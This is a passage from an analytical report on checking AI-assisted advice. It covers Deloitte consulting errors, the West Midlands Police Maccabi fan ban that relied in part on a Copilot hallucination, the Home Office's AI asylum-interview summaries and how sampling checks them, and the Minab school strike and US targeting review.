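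In November 2025 a resident, Chris Bruce, complained to Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador, which regulates accountants in the province. The regulator agreed in March 2026 to investigate, but told him in a letter of 28 May that it could not. Brake reported the decision in August. The government's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator. The accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, is registered but had no part in the plan. The regulator added that the work was management consulting and that none of its members had taken part.

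The regulator may have read its powers correctly, but few people reading the plan would have known about the distinction. Bruce pointed out that the plan carried only the name "Deloitte" until a mark on the last page. Ryan Stack, who teaches accounting at Acadia University, told Brake that the consulting arm benefits from the audit arm's reputation without facing the same scrutiny. Auditors are regulated because strangers rely on their word, and patients and nurses in Newfoundland were relying on the consultants in much the same way.

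### Wellington's staffing figures

The dispute in New Zealand is mostly about numbers, and it is unclear whether AI contributed to the errors. In August 2025 the chief executive of Wellington City Council, Matt Prosser, commissioned a NZ$435,000 report from Deloitte on how the council was run. The report, which the council released that November, concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it should, based on staff per 1,000 households, and that cutting them would save about NZ$33.9 million (RNZ, 2025).

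Prosser called the report a "diagnostic snapshot" and said the council's job was now to test it, according to Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025). The main public-sector union, PSA (2025), pointed to a warning in the fine print that the assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. Headlines included the figure of 330 without this warning.

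The council tested the report, and in August 2026 councillors received a paper listing its errors, which Wong (2026) describes in *Mayor*. Deloitte had double-counted current employees and vacant posts, and had used three-year-old employment figures from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. It had also counted part-time staff at full-time salaries and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. Its figure for staff costs was NZ$21.5 million too high. The council's paper put the surplus at 284, before allowing for other assumptions that might be wrong.

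On 1 September the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report. He did not say which parts or how he knew, and his office referred questions to the council paper. Deloitte said that it uses AI tools "where appropriate", that a human must sign off any analysis and findings, and that it was satisfied with the report's conclusions. People also double-count without AI, so the errors are weak evidence for Little's claim.

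Wellington's council was the only buyer in these three cases to check its consultant's report itself, which it could do because it had its own payroll records. Its officials had an interest in the result, because the report recommended cutting their numbers, but they still found that Deloitte's method implied a surplus of 284. But the check came nine months after publication.

### Why the supplier ends up checking itself

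A department that hires a consultant usually lacks the staff or skills to do the work, so it will struggle to judge the result. Rishniw's department could not easily have repeated an analysis of tangled code. But a lack of skills only partly explains why errors were missed, because looking up a cited book takes no knowledge of software. Buyers probably also assume that checking is part of what they are paying for, and Rishniw wrote that her department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance".

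Deloitte continued to check its own work after the errors in the Australian report became public. It reviewed the report again and found more errors. It then carried out what it called an "independent review" under its chief risk officer, who may have been independent of the project team but was not independent of the firm. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), shows that on 3 February 2026 another corrected version replaced the one issued after that review.

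The Department of Finance also asked Deloitte for information while it considered whether the episode was a "significant event" under the government's agreement with the firm. Deloitte replied that it did not think the errors could have a material adverse effect on any of the matters listed in the agreement. By December the department had begun checking the quality of Deloitte's work for the rest of the public service, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). This check is closer to an audit, and it started only because an academic had recognised a colleague's name.

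### What disclosure clauses can catch

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contracts within days of The Independent's story. The outlet's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* sets out the new terms. Suppliers must declare all intended or potential uses of AI in the work before the government awards a contract. The province may assess the risks before or after the award, using any tools it thinks necessary, and may order the supplier to restrict or switch off AI functions. The procurement minister, Barry Petten, says the province may also audit how a supplier uses AI. If the province has someone to do the audits, they could partly fill the gap that the accountants' regulator left.

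A declaration gives the buyer some idea of what to check and strengthens the buyer's position in a dispute. When Rishniw asked for money back, she cited Deloitte's admission that it had broken its internal policy on telling clients about AI, but a breach of contract would have been a firmer basis.

The weakness is that suppliers make the declaration before they start work. Deloitte's Australian team used AI on the citations at the end, which a manager filling in a form months earlier might not have foreseen. A cautious supplier can avoid this problem by declaring that it may use AI for research, drafting and analysis, but such a declaration, though truthful, would be almost useless to a checker. As more firms use AI for nearly everything, most declarations will probably be this broad.

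A disclosure clause also cannot catch errors unrelated to the supplier's AI. It would not have corrected Wellington's double-counting. It might not have helped with Newfoundland's Education Accord, the school plan with invented sources, because its authors said the errors probably entered the text inside government after they had submitted their draft.

A buyer could get more from a clause that ties the last payment to a check of the references by someone the supplier does not employ. *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, by Shmatko, Esau and Cui of GPTZero, counted 19 invented references among the 141 in the Australian report. GPTZero was advertising a citation checker, so the count needs some caution. If it is right, looking up ten references at random would have had a 78% chance of finding at least one fake. Looking up all 141 at five minutes each would take about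 12 hours, but would establish only whether the sources exist. To find out whether they support the claims, the department would need someone who knows the field, as Boughey does, to read them.

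## A police recommendation: the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

A police intelligence report, unlike a published plan, has few readers, and most of them have to trust the force's account of where its information came from. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisers a report on supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play at Aston Villa on 6 November. The report contained at least eight inaccuracies, including a match that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had invented. Maccabi's supporters could not attend the Villa game. Karen Bradley, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into the affair, told the House of Commons that such a ban on foreign supporters was "almost unprecedented", according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*.

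### The advisory group

In Britain a Safety Advisory Group brings together the local council, the police and other bodies to discuss whether a public event will be safe. For football matches, its advice informs the safety certificate that the council issues for the ground. The groups have no legal powers of their own. The government wrote in its reply to the inquiry, printed in the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), that they "do not take binding decisions". In practice Birmingham's group came close to taking one when, after it met on 16 October, its chair wrote to Aston Villa advising the club to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

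The group relied on the police for information about the visiting supporters and had no intelligence staff to test it. This limited its ability to check police advice, even though most of its members worked outside the force's chain of command and it was free to reject what the police recommended.

### From a video call to a ban

The fullest account of the police's part is a letter of 14 January to the Home Secretary from the chief inspector of constabulary, who reports on how well police forces do their work. The letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), draws on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings.

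The force first planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend. On 1 October one of its officers held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed the club's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. The force changed its mind after the call and after reading official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the conversation, and the officer disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

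On 7 October the silver commander, the officer responsible for the operational plan, briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke found this briefing accurate apart from a colleague's remark about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. The proposal had met with some challenge, so on 9 October the group's chair asked the police in writing for a "slightly more clear rationale" for wanting no away supporters. The gold commander, who had overall charge, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained inaccurate statements and gave an unbalanced account of who had done what in Amsterdam. On 16 October other officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors, and the group advised the ban.

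Ministers objected publicly and pressed for other options. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. The silver commander's report for that meeting was far more detailed than the oral briefings, but it repeated the errors in the letter and added new ones.

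The chair sensibly asked twice for better evidence, but both times asked the police, who had already made the recommendation and responded by making their case more strongly. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the group had allowed the police to "further harden their evidence" until it included false claims. The two oral briefings were more accurate than either document the police wrote in answer to the chair.

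### Where AI entered

According to the report of 24 October, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had not played each other. A member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Because the claim first appeared eight days after the group advised the ban, it cannot have influenced that advice.

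By then, however, the police's evidence already included material from AI, and some of it had reached the chair before the group made its first decision. The Home Affairs Committee, which saw confidential material from the force, found that some of the information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, and that several of the main claims about Amsterdam started with a query to Copilot. It did not identify these claims individually. Its examples of questionable information in the letter include people being thrown into the river and disorder "targeted towards Muslim communities", and either could have come from AI or from an officer's misreading.

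Copilot probably did not give the police the idea of a ban. The chair's request of 9 October shows that they preferred to have no away supporters before the gold commander wrote the letter. If a researcher ran the searches to help with the reply, Copilot supplied evidence for a view the force already held, much as ChatGPT seems to have supplied references for a finished text in Tromsø. Nobody has published the dates of the searches or the wording of the queries, so AI may have influenced the force earlier.

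Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to AI. The other seven concern the Ajax match.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling supporters had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
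| 500–600 supporters deliberately targeted Muslim communities | Some supporters targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and Muslim neighbourhoods are generally elsewhere |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver; people also attacked vehicles |
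| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The figure of 5,000 officers shows how such an error can arise without AI. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 during the video call as the number deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. West Midlands Police's records of the call and the letter of 10 October both gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told MPs that 5,000 was a "professional assumption". Anyone who compared the report with the letter the force had sent two weeks earlier would have noticed that the number had more than doubled.

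All seven errors overstate the disorder or the supporters' part in it. If the mistakes had been merely careless, some would probably have understated it. Cooke attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation.

Confirmation bias may also have affected whom the police consulted. They spoke only to the Dutch, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that things had gone more peacefully in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, according to Westminster Brief. Even if the police had corrected every error about Amsterdam, the group would still have judged the supporters largely on evidence from their worst trip.

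### The checks inside the force

Some of the material in the report of 24 October never passed through West Midlands Police's dedicated structure for handling intelligence, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore not validated all the material it relied on. The most senior level of the force signed off the report, but this did not expose the errors.

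The intelligence structure might not have caught the invented match. The person who allegedly used AI was a staff member researching and compiling intelligence for the game, according to an update from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales (IOPC, 2026). Specialists who trusted that colleague's research might have passed the error on. The error about the canal incident should have been easier to catch, because the force already had the Dutch reports that identified the victim as a Maccabi supporter. A second officer only needed to compare them with the draft.

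The force sought one outside opinion, a peer review of its intelligence and decision-making by the UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body. The review was dated 21 October, after the first decision, and it could not examine the written report, which came later. It recorded a serious threat to Maccabi's supporters from people in Birmingham, some of whom had talked of arming themselves. Three days later, the police evidence to the advisory group still concentrated on the danger from the supporters, and the reviewers had no say in what the force told the group.

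### Why the group did not push back

The Home Affairs Committee thought the advisory group should have been more sceptical, since the events in Amsterdam were publicly documented. The mayor of Amsterdam had written about them in November 2024, and the Dutch justice inspectorate had reported on them in May 2025. The group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

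Cooke puts more of the blame on the police. An unusually large number of officers attended the meetings, many of them senior, and they made their case so forcefully that members had "little or no option" but to agree that only a ban would protect the public. A council official might hesitate to reject police advice, knowing they could share the blame if someone were then injured. The group also had less time than it expected, because Aston Villa asked for the group's second meeting to be brought forward to 16 October.

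Some members had strong views, but those views were unlikely to lead them to test the case for a ban. Two councillors on the group had campaigned against the match, and one stayed out of the 24 October meeting after being advised to. The committee could not establish whether political pressure affected the decision. It recommended keeping elected politicians off such groups, which would remove the suspicion of political pressure but would not make the remaining members better able to check intelligence.

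The people with most reason to question the police's account were not consulted in time. The force told the group that Jewish community groups shared the concerns about the match, but before the decision it had spoken only to the Community Security Trust, a national charity that protects British Jews. The trust's representative had warned that he did not speak for local Jews and that a ban would feel like an attack on their community. The committee thought local Jewish representatives might have offered a different view of the supporters. Nobody in the force or the group had the job of playing devil's advocate in their absence.

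Two outside authorities could also have questioned the force. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who holds it to account, received its information about Amsterdam, and his letter to MPs on 20 November raised no concerns about it. At a hearing on 1 December, he told them he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. He also quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted that intelligence. The Home Office learned on 8 October that a ban was likely, but ministers cannot overrule a police force's risk assessment. The committee thought a private offer of money and support at that stage might have changed the outcome.

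### How the errors came to light

*The Sunday Times* put the claims in the leaked report of 24 October to the Dutch police and published their response on 23 November. According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv FC*, an MP told the Commons that the Dutch had called the claims "not true" and "obviously inaccurate". As with the invented references in earlier cases, contacting the supposed source was decisive. The newspaper could do this only because someone had leaked a document containing sensitive intelligence, and no force would want to rely on leaks as a check.

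The Dutch response was not conclusive by itself. Cooke points out that only some of the report came from the video call, so the Dutch police would not have recognised the rest. Guildford also suggested to MPs that politicians had pressed the Dutch police to change their account. But the mayor's letter and the inspectorate's report were written long before the Birmingham match was in dispute, and both describe some initial disorder by Maccabi supporters followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people. The inspectorate's report is better corroboration than the letter, because the mayor wrote partly on behalf of the Amsterdam police chief.

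The Dutch police did confirm saying that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, a remark that had weighed heavily with the British officers. They told the committee that the reason was the clashes between supporters and locals, not only the supporters' behaviour. A British officer could easily have taken the remark as a judgment of the supporters, and without a recording or the original notes, nobody can now check what else he heard.

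It took longer to find out about Copilot. On 1 December Guildford, who led the force, told MPs that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He admitted that Copilot had been used in a letter to the committee on 12 January, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports. The committee accepted that he had not known before the second hearing, although others in the force had. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not at first told him. MPs still criticised him for failing to find out after they had asked him directly. The inspectors also got a wrong answer from Guildford, but they then interviewed people closer to the work.

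### Would accurate evidence have changed the decision?

Hobbs (2026), in *Viewpoint*, a commentary for the trade publication Police Oracle, argued that the ban was harsh but justifiable despite the errors. There is a fair case for this. The committee agreed that the match carried a real risk, based partly on high-confidence intelligence from early September about tension in Birmingham. The force also remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw supporters in 2023 and wanted to avoid a repeat. The oral briefing given immediately before the ban did not contain the letter's errors.

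On the other hand, the police had been planning for away supporters until they considered what had happened in Amsterdam, which the peer review identified as the "tipping point". The errors therefore concerned the evidence that mattered most. Cooke thinks the commanders would have had the letter's inaccurate claims in mind when they settled on their recommendation, even though their colleagues did not repeat them aloud.

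The force preferred a ban early on, so it would probably have recommended one anyway. It is less clear that the group would have agreed. An accurate account would have described some disorderly visiting supporters and a serious threat to the visitors from local people. That might have led members to ask more about other ways of protecting everyone, such as escorting the visitors and keeping them apart from home supporters and residents. The force had considered such options, but the group heard mainly about the danger the visiting supporters posed.

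### What has changed

The committee asked the government to consider how much challenge advisory groups should have the resources to provide, and whether they need a way to refer unusually sensitive decisions upwards. In its reply, published by the Home Affairs Committee in April 2026, the government promised new guidance to strengthen challenge but declined for now to create a formal referral route. It agreed that members should be chosen for their expertise, but left councils to decide who sits on the groups. In Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the council's leader accepted that the council had work to do and stressed that the police had been the "key drivers" of the ban.

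Guildford announced his retirement in January. On 26 August the IOPC said it was investigating him, another senior officer and the staff member who allegedly used AI for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also alleges that Guildford and two of the officers failed, among other things, to check or oversee the report properly. These allegations are not findings and may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC's update says the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision to ban", but the group had first advised the ban on 16 October, so the briefing can only have helped to keep it in place.

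The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists several recommendations about AI. Chief constables should ensure robust quality assurance of AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments, and the College of Policing should update its guidance on intelligence to cover AI. New national guidance for advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, should require members to declare where they have used AI and to have a human verify its output.

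A proper check of AI-assisted material would have caught the West Ham error. It would have missed any of the other seven errors that people made, unless the force checked the whole report to the same standard. West Midlands Police says it has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work, but nobody had authorised the use of Copilot in the first place. A declaration could also miss unauthorised use. If the advisory group had asked the force in October whether its report relied on AI, the commanders might well have said no and believed it.

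## Sampling high-volume advice: AI summaries in British asylum cases

West Midlands Police wrote a single report for the meeting of 24 October, and a newspaper, a parliamentary committee and a team of inspectors eventually examined it. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI to write advice on thousands of asylum cases, and often only one caseworker reads each piece. It would be impractical to check all of this advice as thoroughly, so the Home Office has checked a sample. Sampling can show how often the AI's summaries fail, but it does little to help a claimant whose own summary is wrong.

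### Two tools for two kinds of evidence

To decide an asylum claim, a caseworker has to judge whether the claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. That judgement depends on the claimant's account, given mainly in an interview, and on conditions in the country they left. The Home Office has an AI tool for each. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on countries of origin. Caseworkers use it when they prepare for the interview and when they write the decision.

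*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its publisher, Open Rights Group, is a British digital rights group that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

Neither tool can grant or refuse a claim, but both write new text instead of pointing the caseworker to the original passages. Lawyers warned in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) that this text may leave out crucial information. Suppose a claimant mentions only once in a long transcript that the police came back to look for her after she had fled. If the summary omitted this, a caseworker who relied on it might decide that she was no longer in danger and would see no sign that anything was missing.

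### What the pilots tested

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, published in April 2025, compares caseworkers who had each tool with colleagues who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
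| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Technical specialists checked every summary in the pilot before caseworkers received it, and removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This is some evidence that summaries do no harm once a specialist has approved them. The review did not cover decisions made with unscreened summaries, which nearly all caseworkers now receive.

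Other results come from very few people. The Home Office reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this was about six people. None of the 11 caseworkers it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, though people who rely too heavily on a tool may not realise it. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small and the units in them were not representative. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring their accuracy afterwards.

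The published evaluation of the search tool gives users' opinions but no error rate. Of 39 people who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and two (5%) were not. The borders inspectorate's chief inspector, Tuckett (2026), later found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the tool's reliability "varied". Inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters without permission.

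### What specialists found after the rollout

Home Office experts checked 203 interview summaries between April and July 2026, according to ministers' answers, ministers' letters and freedom of information responses that Open Rights Group collected over six months. In the first round, 45 summaries (22%) failed and 139 passed, leaving 19 with neither result. The experts then rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's calculation from these results that 15% of the whole sample was unfit for use even after the second check.

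The group stresses that both figures are well above the pilot's 9%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since 30 failures among 203 summaries mean the true rate is probably between roughly 11% and 20%, if the experts chose the summaries at random. But the pilot's specialists and the later experts applied different tests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary now fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Experts also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove one. The newer test may therefore be stricter about usefulness and more lenient about omissions, so nobody can tell from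 these figures whether the tool has got worse.

The group's best-known figure, that experts checked 0.3% of summaries, is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate assumes about 70,000, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month for four months, but the tool became operational only on 27 April. According to Tuckett, about 58,500 claims in total were waiting for a first decision in October 2025, so 70,000 interview summaries by the end of July seems too many. The true share is probably higher than 0.3%. Even if the tool produced only 10,000 summaries, experts checked about 2% of them.

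Open Rights Group also states that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries, which seems inconsistent with its own account of 203 checks. A more accurate criticism would be that the routine checks on asylum decisions don't cover the summary.

The evidence on the search tool is simpler and more worrying. In April 2026 the asylum minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that experts were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. Norris said in another answer that the Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask. It could therefore still take a sample of these questions and compare the tool's replies with the country notes.

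### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office's main argument is that the summary is only an aid. Norris wrote that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks on decisions cover whether they considered every document. If caseworkers always read everything, a bad summary should cause little harm. Many also work under an "interview-decide" model, in which, as the name suggests, the interviewer makes the decision. These caseworkers may use the summary to refresh their memory, and would have a good chance of noticing a serious mistake.

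A briefing by Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London objects that caseworkers do not have to check AI output against the original (Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*). Norris's answer is consistent with this, because a caseworker can read both the summary and the transcript without comparing them. They may read the summary first and then skim the transcript, mainly for what the summary led them to expect.

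Illingworth's stronger objection is that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot were measured as time spent reviewing transcripts. Readers may save some of that time by finding their way around a transcript faster, but they probably save some by reading less of it. Caseworkers also have reason to hurry, since 84% of the 252 who responded to a survey in the summer of 2025 told inspectors that senior managers prioritised quantity over quality.

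Caseworkers can report bad summaries to the feedback inbox, which gives some idea of how well human review is working. Illingworth found that they sent seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, there would have been 1,500 to report. Caseworkers either missed most of the problems or did not think them worth reporting.

Caseworkers without AI also overlook things. In the year to October 2025, before the summary tool's rollout, routine quality checks rated only 54% of decisions satisfactory, against a target of 75%. Inspectors' own case reviews found poor recording and assessment of relevant facts. The pilot did not measure how often a caseworker reading a 50-page transcript misses a fact that the AI would have included, so it is difficult to say whether the summaries make decisions better or worse.

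All these checks take place inside the Home Office. It says it is not planning an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That reason is less persuasive because the Home Office has already given the tools to every caseworker.

### What a sample can detect

Suppose the tool writes 10,000 summaries and experts check 0.3% of them, chosen at random. That is 30 summaries. Suppose too that 1% of all the summaries, or 100, contain a particular error, such as presenting the interviewer's suggestion as the claimant's own statement. Each summary the experts pick has a 99% chance of being free of this error, so the chance that the error appears anywhere in their sample is

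1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

The error will therefore be absent from the sample about three times in four. When it is present, an expert reviewer still has to notice it. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the overall chance of finding it falls to about 17%.

Larger samples do much better, as the same formula shows for a large batch of summaries.

| Summaries checked | Error in 10% of summaries | Error in 1% | Error in 0.1% |
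|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 203 | Over 99% | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 63% |

The accuracy of an estimated error rate depends much more on the number of summaries checked than on the percentage. A random sample of 203 gives nearly as good an estimate for 70,000 summaries as for 10,000. The 0.3% figure is therefore a weaker criticism of the Home Office's ability to measure the tool's failures than it sounds. It is more useful as a measure of protection for claimants. If the figure is right, each claimant had about a 1 in 345 chance that an expert would check their summary.

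Random samples are also poor at finding errors that affect a small group. If 2% of claimants speak a particular language, a sample of 203 will include about four of them. If the tool got half of that group's summaries wrong, the experts would see about two failures, too few to reveal a pattern. The experts could check extra cases from small groups, which would be sensible here because the pilots were too small to compare outcomes for all kinds of claimants.

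But a sample of this size can directly help few claimants. If 15% of 10,000 summaries are unfit for use, 1,500 claimants are affected, and a sample of 30 will include about four or five of them. Those few benefit only if the expert checks the summary before the caseworker uses it, or if someone reopens the decision. The others benefit only if the results lead the Home Office to repair the tool or stop using it. The Home Office could make this more likely by publishing in advance the failure rate at which it would suspend the tool.

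### The cost of reading the transcript

In the pilot, the tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of their usual review time, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it. If a checker also needs 72 minutes to read the transcript for omissions, checking one summary properly takes more than three times as much time as the summary saves.

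For 10,000 summaries, the tool would save about 3,800 hours, but comparing every summary with its transcript would take 12,000 hours. Checking 3% of them would take 360 hours, less than a tenth of the time saved. The Home Office could therefore check a much larger sample than 0.3% and still save time, but it could not check them all.

References to pages in the transcript would let caseworkers confirm what a summary contains faster, but they would still have to read the rest of the transcript to learn what is missing. The designers left references out of the pilot's summaries to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved.

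Claimants could spot many omissions much faster, because they already know what they said. Illingworth points out that they can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary. In April Norris said that the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used". Comparing the summary to an official's private notes is reasonable if the caseworker has read the whole transcript, but much less so if the caseworker has read the summary instead of part of it. Showing claimants the summary would add a step, and many would need an interpreter, but every case would then be checked by someone with independent knowledge of the facts.

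### Appeals as a later check

When the Home Office refuses an asylum claim, the claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal. An appeal is a more independent check than any inside the department, but it is slow. Appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

Appellants may be able to win without the AI summary. If the refusal letter ignores something in the interview record, their lawyers can point to the passage. But without the summary, they cannot easily show that it caused the mistake or that the same fault may affect other claimants, and they may not even know to ask for it. Lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group, a campaign group, think the Home Office's use of the tools is likely to be unlawful, partly because claimants have no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data, though their advice is not a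 court ruling.

Appeals also catch only mistaken refusals, because people who receive asylum have no reason to challenge the decision. In the summer of 2025 a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. If a summary leads to a grant of asylum by making a weak claim look strong, the error won't be found through an appeal.

The tribunal's findings also don't reliably reach the people who could fix the tool. Tuckett found that, after a change of computer system, the Home Office could not give its decision-making units data on how their cases fared on appeal. It expected to solve this by the end of 2025. Until it does, judges could overturn many refusals that relied on the same kind of faulty summary without anyone connecting the cases.

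Tribunal judges may come to miss some of the same details as caseworkers. Immigration judges have had training in a restricted version of Copilot that can summarise cases, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. A judge's summary could omit the same detail as the caseworker's, a correlated error. An appellant's lawyer can still point the judge to page 38, but an appellant without a lawyer may not know that anyone has missed it.

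## Verifying military targets: the strike on a school in Minab

A missile strike cannot be reversed, so checking a proposed target protects people only if the check catches mistakes before the strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Its building had once belonged to the base, and American target records still described the building as military.

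The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary American assessment found the US at fault, according to an official quoted in NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The missiles appear to have been Tomahawks, which no other country in the war uses. The Pentagon has not published its full review, so most of the public evidence about the checks comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and the Los Angeles Times. Some of these officials may have wanted to protect their own part of the military.

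Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). NPR reported at least 165 deaths in March, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no complete list of the dead.

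### How a target gets approved

*When Intelligence Fails*, published in the legal journal Just Security, describes the official procedure in the US military's targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60. A commander first sets objectives. Staff then develop and rank possible targets and work out which weapons would suit them. The commander decides what to strike and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the results.

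Staff should catch a mistake about what a building is while they are developing the target. Officers have to confirm that the site is a lawful military objective, using current data and every available source of intelligence, and may not simply accept a database label. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command. International law also requires anyone planning an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The US has not joined the treaty that contains this wording, but lawyers widely regard the duty as binding on all countries.

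Another process, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. So the manual requires accurate data but leaves the main test of that data to the commander's discretion. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used vetting.

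Some commands also have civilian-harm teams. According to NPR, these teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up "no-strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites.

| Check | Required? | What it tests | Could it catch an outdated record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Yes | Whether the site is a military objective now | Yes, if officers look beyond the database |
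| Target vetting | No | Whether the intelligence is accurate | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Legal review | Yes | Whether the strike would be lawful on the facts provided | Only if the lawyer questions the facts |
| Civilian-harm advice | Depends on the command having staff | Where civilians are, and what is on the no-strike list | Yes, if the team examines the site |
| Commander's approval | Yes | Whether to strike | Only if someone passes on a doubt |

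A target can pass legal review and get a commander's approval without anyone looking at the building again. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have exposed the error. The lawyer and the commander would have made the same mistake, however carefully they read the file.

### What Maven does

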